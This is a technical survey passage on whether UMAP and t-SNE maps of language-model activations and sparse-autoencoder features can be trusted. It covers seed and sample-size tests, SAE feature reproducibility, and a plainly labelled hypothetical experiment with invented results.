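The weights would fall off faster with distance in a real run with 8,000 neighbours than in the run that replaced it, so the two are not equivalent. If anything, the replacement is the harder test because it gives distant neighbours more influence.

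The step also serves as a subsample test, because it reduces the sample to an eighth of its size. A structure that appears in both maps has remained despite simultaneous changes in n and, by a large amount, n_neighbors. This is good evidence for the coarse features of the serpent but weaker evidence for finer ones, because Wang and colleagues compared the maps by eye and gave no measure such as Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap.

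### Training the model again

The model had four versions, each trained with different starting weights and a different order of training data. All four maps had similar stripes, the same kinds of token towards the head and tail, and a spacing fin.

This is a more demanding test than seed stability because the network changes, not just UMAP's random numbers. An accident of one training run or one UMAP run would be unlikely to appear four times, but a distortion that UMAP produces from any data of this shape could.

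The fin developed differently across the four maps. In the main version, a cluster of spacing tokens had separated from the body by training step 9,000 and later rejoined it. Something similar happened in one other version but not in the remaining two, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why. They checked that the gap in the main version was still there with n_neighbors at 125, but this check covered a much narrower range of settings than the full sweep. UMAP can break a narrow bridge in continuous data, as it did with the noisy Swiss roll, so the separation is the least secure of their findings.

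### Findings that do not need the map

Calculations on the original vectors also support several claims about the serpent. The first principal component held 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training, when the second held 2.62%, so the data themselves are long and thin.

| What the map shows | Evidence from the original vectors |
|---|---|
| A long, thin body | The first component holds 95.19% of the variance |
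| Induction tokens opposite word endings | The two groups lie at opposite ends of the second component |
| The body thickens as the model learns induction | Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rises from 2.3% to 6.4% |
| A streak of numbers | The fifth component picks out numbers |
| A fin ordered by the number of preceding spaces | The average vector changes steadily with that number |
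| The fin detaches and rejoins | None |

As the other main check, Wang and colleagues tracked each head's average susceptibility for each category of token over the course of training, using about 2 million tokens. The averages for induction tokens begin to change rapidly shortly before step 10,000, which fits the thickening of the body on the map. These averages don't use neighbours or a layout, so UMAP's problems don't affect them, but they can only confirm differences between categories that someone has already defined.

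They also repeated the principal component analysis (PCA) on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each collection, and reported how much each component's make-up varied. This tests the PCA on fresh samples, but not the UMAP map.

The spacing fin shows why they used UMAP. In a plot of the first three principal components, the fin is invisible and its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the head. The differences that separate them must therefore lie mostly in the remaining components, which together hold only 1.6% of the variance. UMAP can still detect these differences because tokens at the same position along the body differ mainly in these small directions, which therefore determine which tokens are nearest neighbours. So the fin probably reflects a real difference, but its size on the map is a poor guide to how large that difference is.

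### Testing the fin by changing the training data

A map can suggest an experiment on the model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, retrained the model on text in which they had shortened every run of consecutive spaces to one, then mapped the new model on the original text, which still contained the long runs. The tokens that had formed the fin were now spread out towards the tail. Since the tokens were the same kind as before, the change must come from what the model had learned, though UMAP may have exaggerated it.

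They also tried to grow a new fin. They replaced half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets and retrained the model. Its map had a fin of brackets, ordered by the number of brackets before each one. This result is harder to interpret because they mapped the new model on the altered text, which contained many long runs of brackets. Those runs might form a fin even in a model that had never trained on them. Mapping the original model on the same altered text would show whether the fin depends on the retraining.

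Wang and Murfet tested induction without a map. When they removed the influence of strong induction patterns from training, the second component's share of the variance was 0.98%, compared with 2.96% in a model retrained without this change. The share is only a rough measure of how much induction a model does, because it was also lower, at 2.16%, when they gave the same patterns four times their normal weight. It also depends somewhat on how it is estimated. For the original model, it was 2.62% in the 2025 paper and 2.24% in this one, which used smaller steps and more draws, but that difference is much smaller than the drop from 2.96% to 0.98%.

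### From pictures to clusters in the original space

The same group later stopped relying on UMAP for evidence. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and called their UMAP picture "purely illustrative". They looked for clusters instead in the graph that links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours among the original vectors. They judged each cluster by its conductance, the share of its total link weight that goes to points outside it. Conductance is near 0 for an almost isolated group and near 1 for a random set of tokens.

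They found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics. When they recomputed the vectors with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same groups of tokens still had conductance well below 1. About half of the clusters (259) also matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on another Pythia model.

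This avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional layout, but the number 510 still depends on the sample size. The algorithm ignores groups of fewer than 20 tokens, and its settings limit each search to about 10,000 tokens. If the smallest group a search finds is almost the whole region it has reached, the algorithm treats that region as part of the main body. With ten times as many tokens and the same settings, a group of 5 would grow to about 50 and could count as a cluster, while a group of 5,000 would grow to 50,000 and might be treated as part of the main body. The number also depends on the model. The same procedure found between 241 and 358 clusters in the larger models, and Gordon and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower counts, including noisier distances in higher dimensions.

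The comparison with random sets is also an easy test to pass, because any group of tokens with something in common, such as the same word, would probably have lower conductance than a random set. The clusters persist across models, so they are not peculiar to one small model. But all the models processed the same token sequences, so other texts might give different clusters.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026), another follow-up, uses UMAP to map 38,019 simple automata that give the same outputs on a set of test strings but work differently inside. Each dot is a whole machine. This map can be checked against a complete description of how the machines work, which nobody can do for a language model. Machines that send accepted and rejected strings through separate internal states form a large cluster. The same distinction appears without the map,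 because in this set a machine has that property exactly when certain blocks of its susceptibility matrix have a rank of at most 2.

### Six maps of the same activations

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which supplied the fivefold comparison of sample sizes above, maps actual activations. The activations for LLaMa-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, come from 64 passages of old books, each 2,048 tokens long. Each dot is one token's output from either the attention part or the MLP (the part that processes each token separately) of one block. The map covers 22 middle blocks, so a token supplies up to 44 dots.

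The main finding of *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* is that attention outputs and MLP outputs occupy different regions of the map. PCA shows the same separation after averaging over the passages. After a reviewer asked whether the UMAP maps were stable, the paper gained an appendix with six maps for LLaMa, all of which show the separation. This is fairly good evidence that the separation is stable, because the two groups are labeled in advance and checking it doesn't require counting patches or judging where one ends.

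Three of the six maps also contained a few extreme outliers. In two of them, the outliers moderately squeezed the other dots together, and in the third they compressed the main cluster into a small part of the picture. A full day of adjusting the settings did not fix the problem. A reader who saw only one map could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the activations contain a few very unusual points, depending on which map it was.

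In one map, the outliers came from 2 of the first 15 passages. One passage contained a single outlier, the full stop after the title of a recipe. The other contained 137, nearly all for a vertical bar and all from the attention output of one block. The bars' vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to each other but only about 0.08 to the full stop's vector. The map still put the bars and the full stop in practically the same place, so this small, distant cluster did not represent a group of similar activations.

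Outliers almost always appear when UMAP is fitted to 500,000 points, but often don't with 100,000. The appendix tentatively suggests that a few rare points cause them, and that a larger sample is more likely to include one. This would fit the results if 40 of the 5.8 million activations could each cause outliers, since a random 100,000 would include at least one of them about half the time, and a random 500,000 about 97% of the time. But 40 was chosen to match the results, and if there are hundreds of such points, as the appendix notes, a sample of 100,000 would rarely miss them all. The cause could instead be a change in how UMAP behaves as n grows.

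Another way to check a map is to compare it with one made by a different method. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports clear clusters of final-layer activations in both UMAP and spectral maps of several models. The two methods are not fully independent, however, because UMAP starts from a spectral layout by default.

### Tokens are not independent draws

The convergence theorems in earlier sections assume that the points are independent draws from one distribution. Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, a style and much of their context.

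*Priors in Time* (2025) finds that activations at different positions in a text are correlated, and that this pattern changes along the text. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a feature leaves a trace in the activations of later tokens, and that information about earlier features helps reconstruct those activations. The improvement disappears when the training data are shuffled. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes these correlations as a count of how much more often two positions share underlying features than expected by chance.

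The standard formula for averages gives a rough idea of the cost. If a sample has n tokens, with m from each document, and any two tokens from the same document have a correlation of r, then an average over the sample is as precise as an average over

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tokens. The table applies this to 64 passages like those in the LLaMa study, leaving out the first token of each as its UMAP maps do. The correlations are only examples.

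| Sample | Tokens | Effective size if r = 0.01 | Effective size if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 passages of 2,047 tokens | 131,008 | 6,100 | 640 |
| 64 passages twice as long | 262,016 | 6,200 | 640 |
| 128 passages of 2,047 tokens | 262,016 | 12,200 | 1,270 |

Doubling the number of passages doubles the effective sample size, but making each passage twice as long adds almost nothing. In practice, correlations between tokens usually weaken with distance, so longer passages would help somewhat more than this.

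Taking many tokens from the same document can distort a neighbour map in ways that it does not distort an average. If a token's nearest neighbours mostly come from its own document, the map may show documents as clusters, and more tokens from the same documents would only make these clusters denser. Consecutive tokens can also form a strip. A run of 600 spaces supplies up to 600 dots, each with one more preceding space than the last, so a few long runs could trace part of a spacing fin. The averages over 2 million tokens make it unlikely that the whole fin arises this way, but its outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces, may depend on a few texts.

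Dependence between tokens also weakens checks that split one collection of them at random. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* fitted UMAP to 100,000 activations and plotted a different 500,000, which guards against overfitting the map to particular points. But both sets came from the same 64 passages, and often from the same tokens, so the plotted points were not a new sample of text.

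Maps of tokens could still converge as the sample grows. Averages over dependent data converge if the number of separate documents keeps growing, and a map that converges for independent points may well do the same. However, *Priors in Time* reports that the intrinsic dimension of the activations rises steadily with position in the text, so adding tokens by using longer passages also changes the distribution that the map is supposed to represent.

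## Maps of learned features

A feature map gains points only when researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE), which may not learn the same features as the smaller one. The map's stability therefore depends on whether the larger SAE learns the old features again, as well as on UMAP.

### What a larger sample means

The limit theorems for t-SNE assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. SAE features don't meet this assumption, because an SAE learns them together and each feature depends on what the others cover. Doubling the dictionary changes the old features as well as adding new ones, whereas increasing a sample of tokens from 10,000 to 20,000 leaves the first 10,000 vectors unchanged.

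One common change is feature splitting. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, full stops and commas. Citing work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, they report that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) matched each feature of a larger SAE to the most similar feature of a smaller one. Some features recurred, while others had little in common with even their closest match.

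Feature splitting can change the shape of a map. With n_neighbors at 15, UMAP links each feature only to its 15 nearest neighbours. If a feature splits into more than 15 close variants, they can fill one another's neighbour lists and lose their own links to other features. A group that was part of a larger cluster can then become a separate one, even though the language model has not changed.

According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a widening SAE keeps refining its categories until every activation direction has its own concept. In that limit, a feature map would be much like a token map. Real dictionaries are far smaller, and their features don't simply follow the distribution of the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports an artificial test in which the number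 of SAE features for a group of concepts grew as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.5 times as many features. A limit theorem for feature maps would first require a proof that the distribution of features settles as the dictionary grows.

Larger dictionaries, more training data and new seeds affect the dots differently.

| Change | Number of dots | Effect on the features |
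|---|---|---|
| More training data | Same | Their directions shift |
| Larger dictionary | Larger | Some recur, some split and some are new |
| New random seed | Same | Some recur and some do not |

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of training data affects the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, the direction that most feature maps show. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, they compared small training runs with a run on 500 million activations. The fraction of shared features was 2% after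 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

At 25 million, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, so an SAE can seem fully trained by this usual measure while most of its features are still changing. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights. The experiment therefore probably isolates the effect of the data.

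Ghosh and colleagues also prove a kind of consistency for a dictionary of fixed size. As the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed share of them and an SAE trained on all of them approach the same features, apart from their order. The theorem has four conditions:

- Both runs have the same objective.
- The average loss on the sample converges to the expected loss.
- Training approaches the best solution for the sample.
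- All the best solutions for the full distribution contain the same features.

The last two conditions are the doubtful ones. SAE training has many local optima, and the best solution may not be unique. Song and colleagues give conditions under which it is unique for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation. But their theorem relies on a special set of activations, which would have about 10³⁶³ members for 16,384 features with k = 64. A smaller set might be enough, but the theorem gives no guarantee for real training runs.

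### Published maps and their checks

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, published in 2024 by the interpretability company Goodfire, presents an interactive UMAP map of features from an intermediate layer of the model. The map has clusters for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the letters and sounds of words. Features for formatting tokens and for text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, often sit alone or in small groups away from the main body.

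Goodfire suggests that these features may have unusually large vectors, or that the networks may have memorised the repeated text. The first explanation works only if the map's distance measure depends on vector length, which many SAEs fix at 1. Goodfire also showed that turning up a feature could make the model talk like a pirate. This tests what the feature does but not where it is on the map, and Goodfire had not verified that neighbouring features for similar behaviours have distinct effects. The map shows only the features available through the company's API. Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the dictionary, including dead features and features for harmful content, so moderation could have caused some of the gaps.

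Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope features, coloured them by hierarchical cluster, and used a language model to name the clusters. They conclude that many features concern programming, which they think reflects the training data. That is plausible, but the number of programming features also depends on how finely the SAE split the topic. The colours and positions come from the same dictionary, so their agreement doesn't show that another dictionary would have the same clusters.

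In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues present SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that shows only features whose written explanations resemble chosen concept words, such as names of animals and foods. They applied it to all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features per layer. On the UMAP maps, the features for everyday concepts formed one dense group in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers and a more integrated group again in the later layers.

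As a check, they also used ball mapper, a variant of Mapper that covers the points with balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links balls that share points. It showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers instead of two. It also exposed a mistake in a UMAP map, which had separated two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space. The number of clusters in a ball mapper view depends on the radius of the balls, so this view doesn't establish how many there are.

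Both of these projects use Gemma Scope. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports, based on information from the DeepMind team, that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Similar maps for different layers of Gemma are therefore poor evidence that the structure would also appear with a different seed.

Other researchers run a clustering program such as HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors and use UMAP to display the clusters. The clusters can have clear themes, such as compass directions or days of the week. But HDBSCAN may classify most of a dictionary as noise, in which case the clusters cover only a small part of it.

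The method used to learn the features also affects the map. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) mapped features from one layer of an image classifier using a standard SAE and a group crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that accounts for symmetries such as rotation. The clusters in the group crosscoder's map largely matched families of features that researchers had already proposed, while the families were much less distinct in the SAE's map. However, the two maps also used different measures of distance, which may explain part of the difference.

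### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature as Ghosh and colleagues. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable.

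Song and colleagues report much higher consistency. Their measure is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries with m decoder vectors each, a_1, …, a_m and a′_1, …, a′_m, it is

PW-MCC = max_π (1/m) Σ_i |cos(a_i, a′_π(i))|

where π runs over all ways of pairing the features one to one. The score is 1 if the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, sign and length of their vectors. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Dictionaries of random directions would score roughly 0.15 at this size, so 0.80 is far above chance.

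Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a matching decoder vector, meaning one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features had a match in at least 95% of them, while 8–10% had a match in at most 5%. Longer training shrank this last group only up to a point, and it still made up about 8% of features after 10 billion tokens.

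*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule but required a match in each of two other runs. For Pythia-70M with k = 64, 64% of the features passed.

| Work | Model | Features | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines above 0.7 | 30% |
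| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average decoder cosine (PW-MCC) | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance of a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |

### Why the figures differ

PW-MCC averages the cosine similarity of paired features, so a value of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are the same. If 30% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.65, the PW-MCC would be 0.74, although only 30% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also report how many pairs fall into each range of similarity. These counts and the average of 0.80 imply that between about 48% and 83% of their pairs are above 0.7. The results from Gerasimov and colleagues and from Lim and colleagues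 are in the same range, so most of their apparent disagreement with Song and colleagues disappears.

Paulo and Belrose's figures are lower partly because their stricter criterion includes the encoder and partly because their dictionaries are larger. They found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the dictionary four times as large, however, the share of stable features fell from 68% to 51% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B but rose from 34% to 39% in one layer of GPT-2. Both groups got nearly the same result whether they paired features one-to-one or let several features share a partner.

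Training settings can matter more than any of this. When Lim and colleagues raised k from 64 to 256, the stable share fell from 64% to 3.4%. Most features at k = 256 never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve, and other SAEs may be much less consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) handles this well by reporting an average cosine, the share above 0.7 and the strict share together.

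Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same training data order in every run. Lim and colleagues think this makes features easier to match, so SAEs from two separate research groups would probably agree less than the table suggests.

### Unstable features in stable subspaces

In the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, a subspace that summarises the unstable features of one SAE summarises those of another almost as well, so the unstable features are not random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE describes the same part of activation space with a different set of directions.

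This can happen in an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained on combinations of these features recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs, although the plane itself was recognisable each time. Any two directions in a plane that don't lie on the same line are enough to describe every point in it, so an SAE has many choices. The condition of a unique best solution can also fail here.

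Shared subspaces imply shared regions on a map only if the subspaces are small, like the plane in the example. The unstable features in GPT-2 spread over many more dimensions. Their effective rank, which measures this spread, is about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the 768 dimensions available. Two random directions in 450 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. The unstable features of two SAEs could therefore lie in the same subspace and still be far apart, and UMAP would put them in different places.

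Lim and colleagues measured how crowded each feature is by its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. If we pick one stable and one unstable feature at random, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because it seems that every run would have to find the isolated features.

A crowded feature might pass the threshold simply because many directions are nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fire. The median correlation was 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded areas. When they rotated the second dictionary at random, crowding no longer predicted anything. (Features that fire together may still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests reporting separately how many matched pairs pass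 a test of their effect on the output.)

This suggests that dots in dense patches are more reproducible than isolated ones. The implication for the isolated dots on Goodfire's map is less clear. Many of them represent text that appears in every chat, and Song and colleagues found that features that fire often are more consistent. A dot can also look isolated on a UMAP map without being isolated in the original space.

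### Whether regions recur

The regions of a feature map could be reproducible even if most of the dots are not. Two fresh samples of tokens have no dots in common, yet their maps can show the same groups. Similarly, two SAEs might each have some features for legal citations but divide the topic differently. Song and colleagues showed that different dictionaries can both be accurate by training SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80 true ones. The learned features matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each run could learn any of several good versions of the same feature.

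To test whether this happens on real maps, researchers could train several SAEs with different starting weights and data orders. They would define regions from the decoder vectors of one SAE before looking at the others, then count how many features from each of the other SAEs fall into each region. The count should leave out features with a close match in the first SAE, since those land in the same region automatically. If the unmatched features also fill the regions in similar proportions, the regions recur. Mapping each SAE separately would then show whether UMAP also arranges those regions in the same way.

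The experiment also needs null data, such as activations from a network with random weights. Regions that recur just as strongly there would reveal little about what the real network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

Splitting makes simple counts unreliable, but *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that allows for it. It weights each feature by its share of the total squared activation. It then uses optimal transport to move all the weight from one dictionary to the other, favoring moves between features that fire together. The result gives the fraction of one group's weight that goes to any other group.

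Suppose a feature splits into four equally strong parts that never fire together. Each part has an activation similarity of 0.5 to the original, so none would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. If these are the only features in the comparison, transport assigns all of the original's weight to the four parts. Suvorikova and colleagues also derive confidence intervals that treat whole documents as the independent units, which avoids assuming that tokens within a document are independent.

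Nobody seems to have published this experiment for dictionaries that differ only in their seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a single UMAP map of two dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2. One dictionary was trained to reconstruct the layer's activations, and the other to preserve the model's output and the activations of later layers. The two sets of features overlapped substantially, but some regions of the map contained features almost entirely from one dictionary.

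| What the features in the region respond to or predict | Features from the reconstruction SAE | Features from the output SAE |
|---|---|---|
| "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Late positions in the text | 91 | 18 |
| Sentence openers such as "However" | 67 | 3 |
| Mostly end-of-text markers | 2 | 48 |

The region for "by" and "from" recurs with different features. The output SAE has features for these words in a broad range of contexts, while the reconstruction SAE has separate features for phrases such as "led by" and "posted by". The last two rows show that a region can also nearly vanish. Braun and colleagues chose these regions because they looked interesting, so the table doesn't indicate how often regions recur with different features or nearly vanish. The SAEs also had different objectives, which is a bigger change than a new seed.

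In a later layer, one region had 593 features from the reconstruction SAE and 2 from the output SAE. The features had no common theme, but they all pointed away from the first principal component of the activations. When Braun and colleagues replaced that component with its value from other text, at every position except the first, the model's output barely changed. A large region on a feature map can therefore come from a direction that has almost no effect on the output.

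Running this comparison across seeds would need little new training because the nine Pythia SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared are public. However, all nine were trained on the data in the same order.

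## How to test a claim read off a map

Suppose a researcher maps activations from one layer of a language model and sees a patch of legal citations set apart from the other dots. To conclude that the model represents legal citations as a distinct group, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The mapped tokens fairly sample the text that the claim is about.
2. The patch recurs in other samples, at other sample sizes and with other settings.
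3. The tokens form a group in the original space, not just on the page.
4. The model uses the difference between these tokens and others.

| Premise | Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | Map text from other sources | The group may be peculiar to the chosen texts |
| Recurrence | Make new maps with fresh documents, several sample sizes and several settings | The patch depends on chance or on a setting |
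| Original space | Look for the group among the original vectors, in documents that played no part in finding it | The layout probably created the patch |
| Use | Change the activations and measure the model's output | There is no evidence that the difference matters to the model |

Many researchers draw conclusions directly from a map. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that people often use distances on these maps to judge how clusters relate, although the maps often distort those distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to form them.

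### Sampling the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that many single neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to encode one simple concept. When the same experiment used a different dataset, the same neuron could appear to encode something else. The patterns were real, but each described the neuron's behaviour on only one dataset.

A token map has the same weakness. If all the legal text comes from one court, the patch may represent that court's citation style. To test this, the researcher can write a rule that identifies citations, apply it to legal text from another source, and check whether those tokens also form a group. If they don't, the claim holds only for the original collection. Taking one token per document prevents a few long documents from forming patches of their own.

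Because t-SNE largely evens out density, a topic with twice as many tokens in the sample tends to cover about twice as much of the map. A large patch is therefore not evidence that the model uses much of its capacity for that topic.

### A worked sample-size test

The experiment below is hypothetical and all its results are invented. It tests whether a t-SNE map settles as the sample grows.

The researcher picks 1,000 anchor tokens from 1,000 documents, then draws two samples of 10,000 tokens, two of 40,000 and two of 160,000. Every sample contains the anchors, but the samples have no other tokens or documents in common. The researcher maps each sample twice, once with a perplexity of 30 and once with a perplexity of one hundredth of the sample size (100, 400 or 1,600). All the maps start from PCA.

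The anchors give two ways to compare maps of different samples. Displacement is the square root of the Procrustes distance d² defined earlier. It is 0 for identical layouts and about 1.4 for unrelated ones. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of an anchor's 15 nearest anchors that are the same in both maps. Two random lists would share a fraction of 15/999 on average, or about 0.015.

The researcher also needs null data, because a method can produce stable structure from data without groups, as UMAP did with the Gaussian cloud in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. The null data are Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so they have the same principal components, with the same variances, but no clusters. The researcher maps them the same way, with 1,000 null anchors.

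| Perplexity | Sizes compared | Displacement, activations | Displacement, null | Overlap, activations | Overlap, null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 10,000 and 40,000 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 40,000 and 160,000 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 160,000 and 160,000 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| n/100 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
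| n/100 | 10,000 and 40,000 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| n/100 | 40,000 and 160,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| n/100 | 160,000 and 160,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Suppose that repeating the experiment changes each number by about 0.03.

At a perplexity of 30, the maps show no sign of stabilizing. Two maps of 160,000 tokens agree less than two maps of 10,000, so the layout depends more on which tokens are sampled as the sample grows. The overlap of 0.40 is still far above chance, so many anchors keep their neighbours while the layout around them changes.

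With perplexity set to n/100, quadrupling both sample sizes roughly halves the displacement, as expected if the maps approach a limit. t-SNE has a limit in some sense when perplexity is a fixed share of n. But the null maps stabilize just as well, so the stable layout could come entirely from the covariance and the PCA initialization, and is not evidence of groups.

The overlap is 0.73 for the activations and 0.43 for the null data, so the activations must have some structure that a Gaussian with the same covariance lacks. That structure could be clusters, but a curved sheet or a few extreme values could also raise the overlap.

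Suppose that 60 of the anchors are legal citations, labelled before any map was made. By chance, about 6% of a citation's nearest anchors would also be citations. In the invented results, the share is close to 90% on every map. At a perplexity of 30, the citations form one patch on the map of 10,000 tokens, three on the map of 40,000 and seven on the map of 160,000. At a perplexity of n/100, they always form one. The claim that citations stay together therefore passes the test, but a claim that there are three kinds of citation, based on the map of 40,000 tokens at a perplexity of 30, does not.

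The test is too coarse to show which individual tokens are next to each other, because an anchor's 15 nearest anchors cover about 1.5% of the sample, or 2,400 dots on the largest map. It also covers a modest range of sample sizes. If the activations vary in ten directions, the bandwidth at a perplexity of 30 shrinks by only 24% between 10,000 and 160,000 tokens.

The appropriate null data depends on the claim. A network with random weights can show whether a structure depends on training. To test claims about how activations change along a text, *Priors in Time* compares the activations with a stationary surrogate, an artificial sequence whose statistics stay the same from start to finish.

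Adding new points to a finished map does not test recurrence. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) fitted UMAP to measurements of cells, then placed uniformly distributed random points on the fitted map. The random points took on a structure similar to the cells'.

### Precision and recall of neighbours

A map can misplace neighbours in two ways, and each threatens a different kind of claim. Let P be the set of a point's neighbours in the original space and Q the set of its neighbours on the map. In the terms of *Optimizing the Information Retrieval Trade-off in Data Visualization Using α-Divergence* (2015),

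precision = |P ∩ Q| / |Q| and recall = |P ∩ Q| / |P|

Low precision means that many dots near the point are false neighbours, which undermines a claim that nearby tokens are similar. Low recall means that many of the point's true neighbours lie elsewhere on the map, which undermines a claim that two patches are separate.

Precision and recall are always equal if we compare a token's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest in the original space (*Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections*, 2018), so sets of different sizes are more informative. For example, if 12 of a token's 15 nearest dots on the map are among its 150 nearest neighbours in the original space, precision is 80%. Most of the nearby dots are then at least fairly similar to the token, even if few of them are among its 15 nearest neighbours in the original space.

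de Bodt and colleagues warn that the absolute values of such scores are hard to interpret, because nobody knows the best score that a given dataset allows. A high score is also weak evidence that a visible pattern is real. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats agreement between t-SNE and UMAP, which both had trustworthiness above 0.99, as strong evidence that a pattern is intrinsic to a language model's activations. But both methods start from nearest neighbours and can make similar mistakes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses trustworthiness only to choose n_neighbors, then tests the maps against separate reference scores for emotion.

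### Comparison with permuted data

*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) describes scDEED, which gives each dot on a map a reliability score and compares it with scores from shuffled data. For each dot, scDEED makes two lists of distances on the map. The first contains the distances to the nearest dots on the map, in increasing order. The second contains the distances to the point's neighbours in the original space, ordered from nearest to farthest in that space. The reliability score is the correlation between the two lists. By default, each list covers half of all the points.

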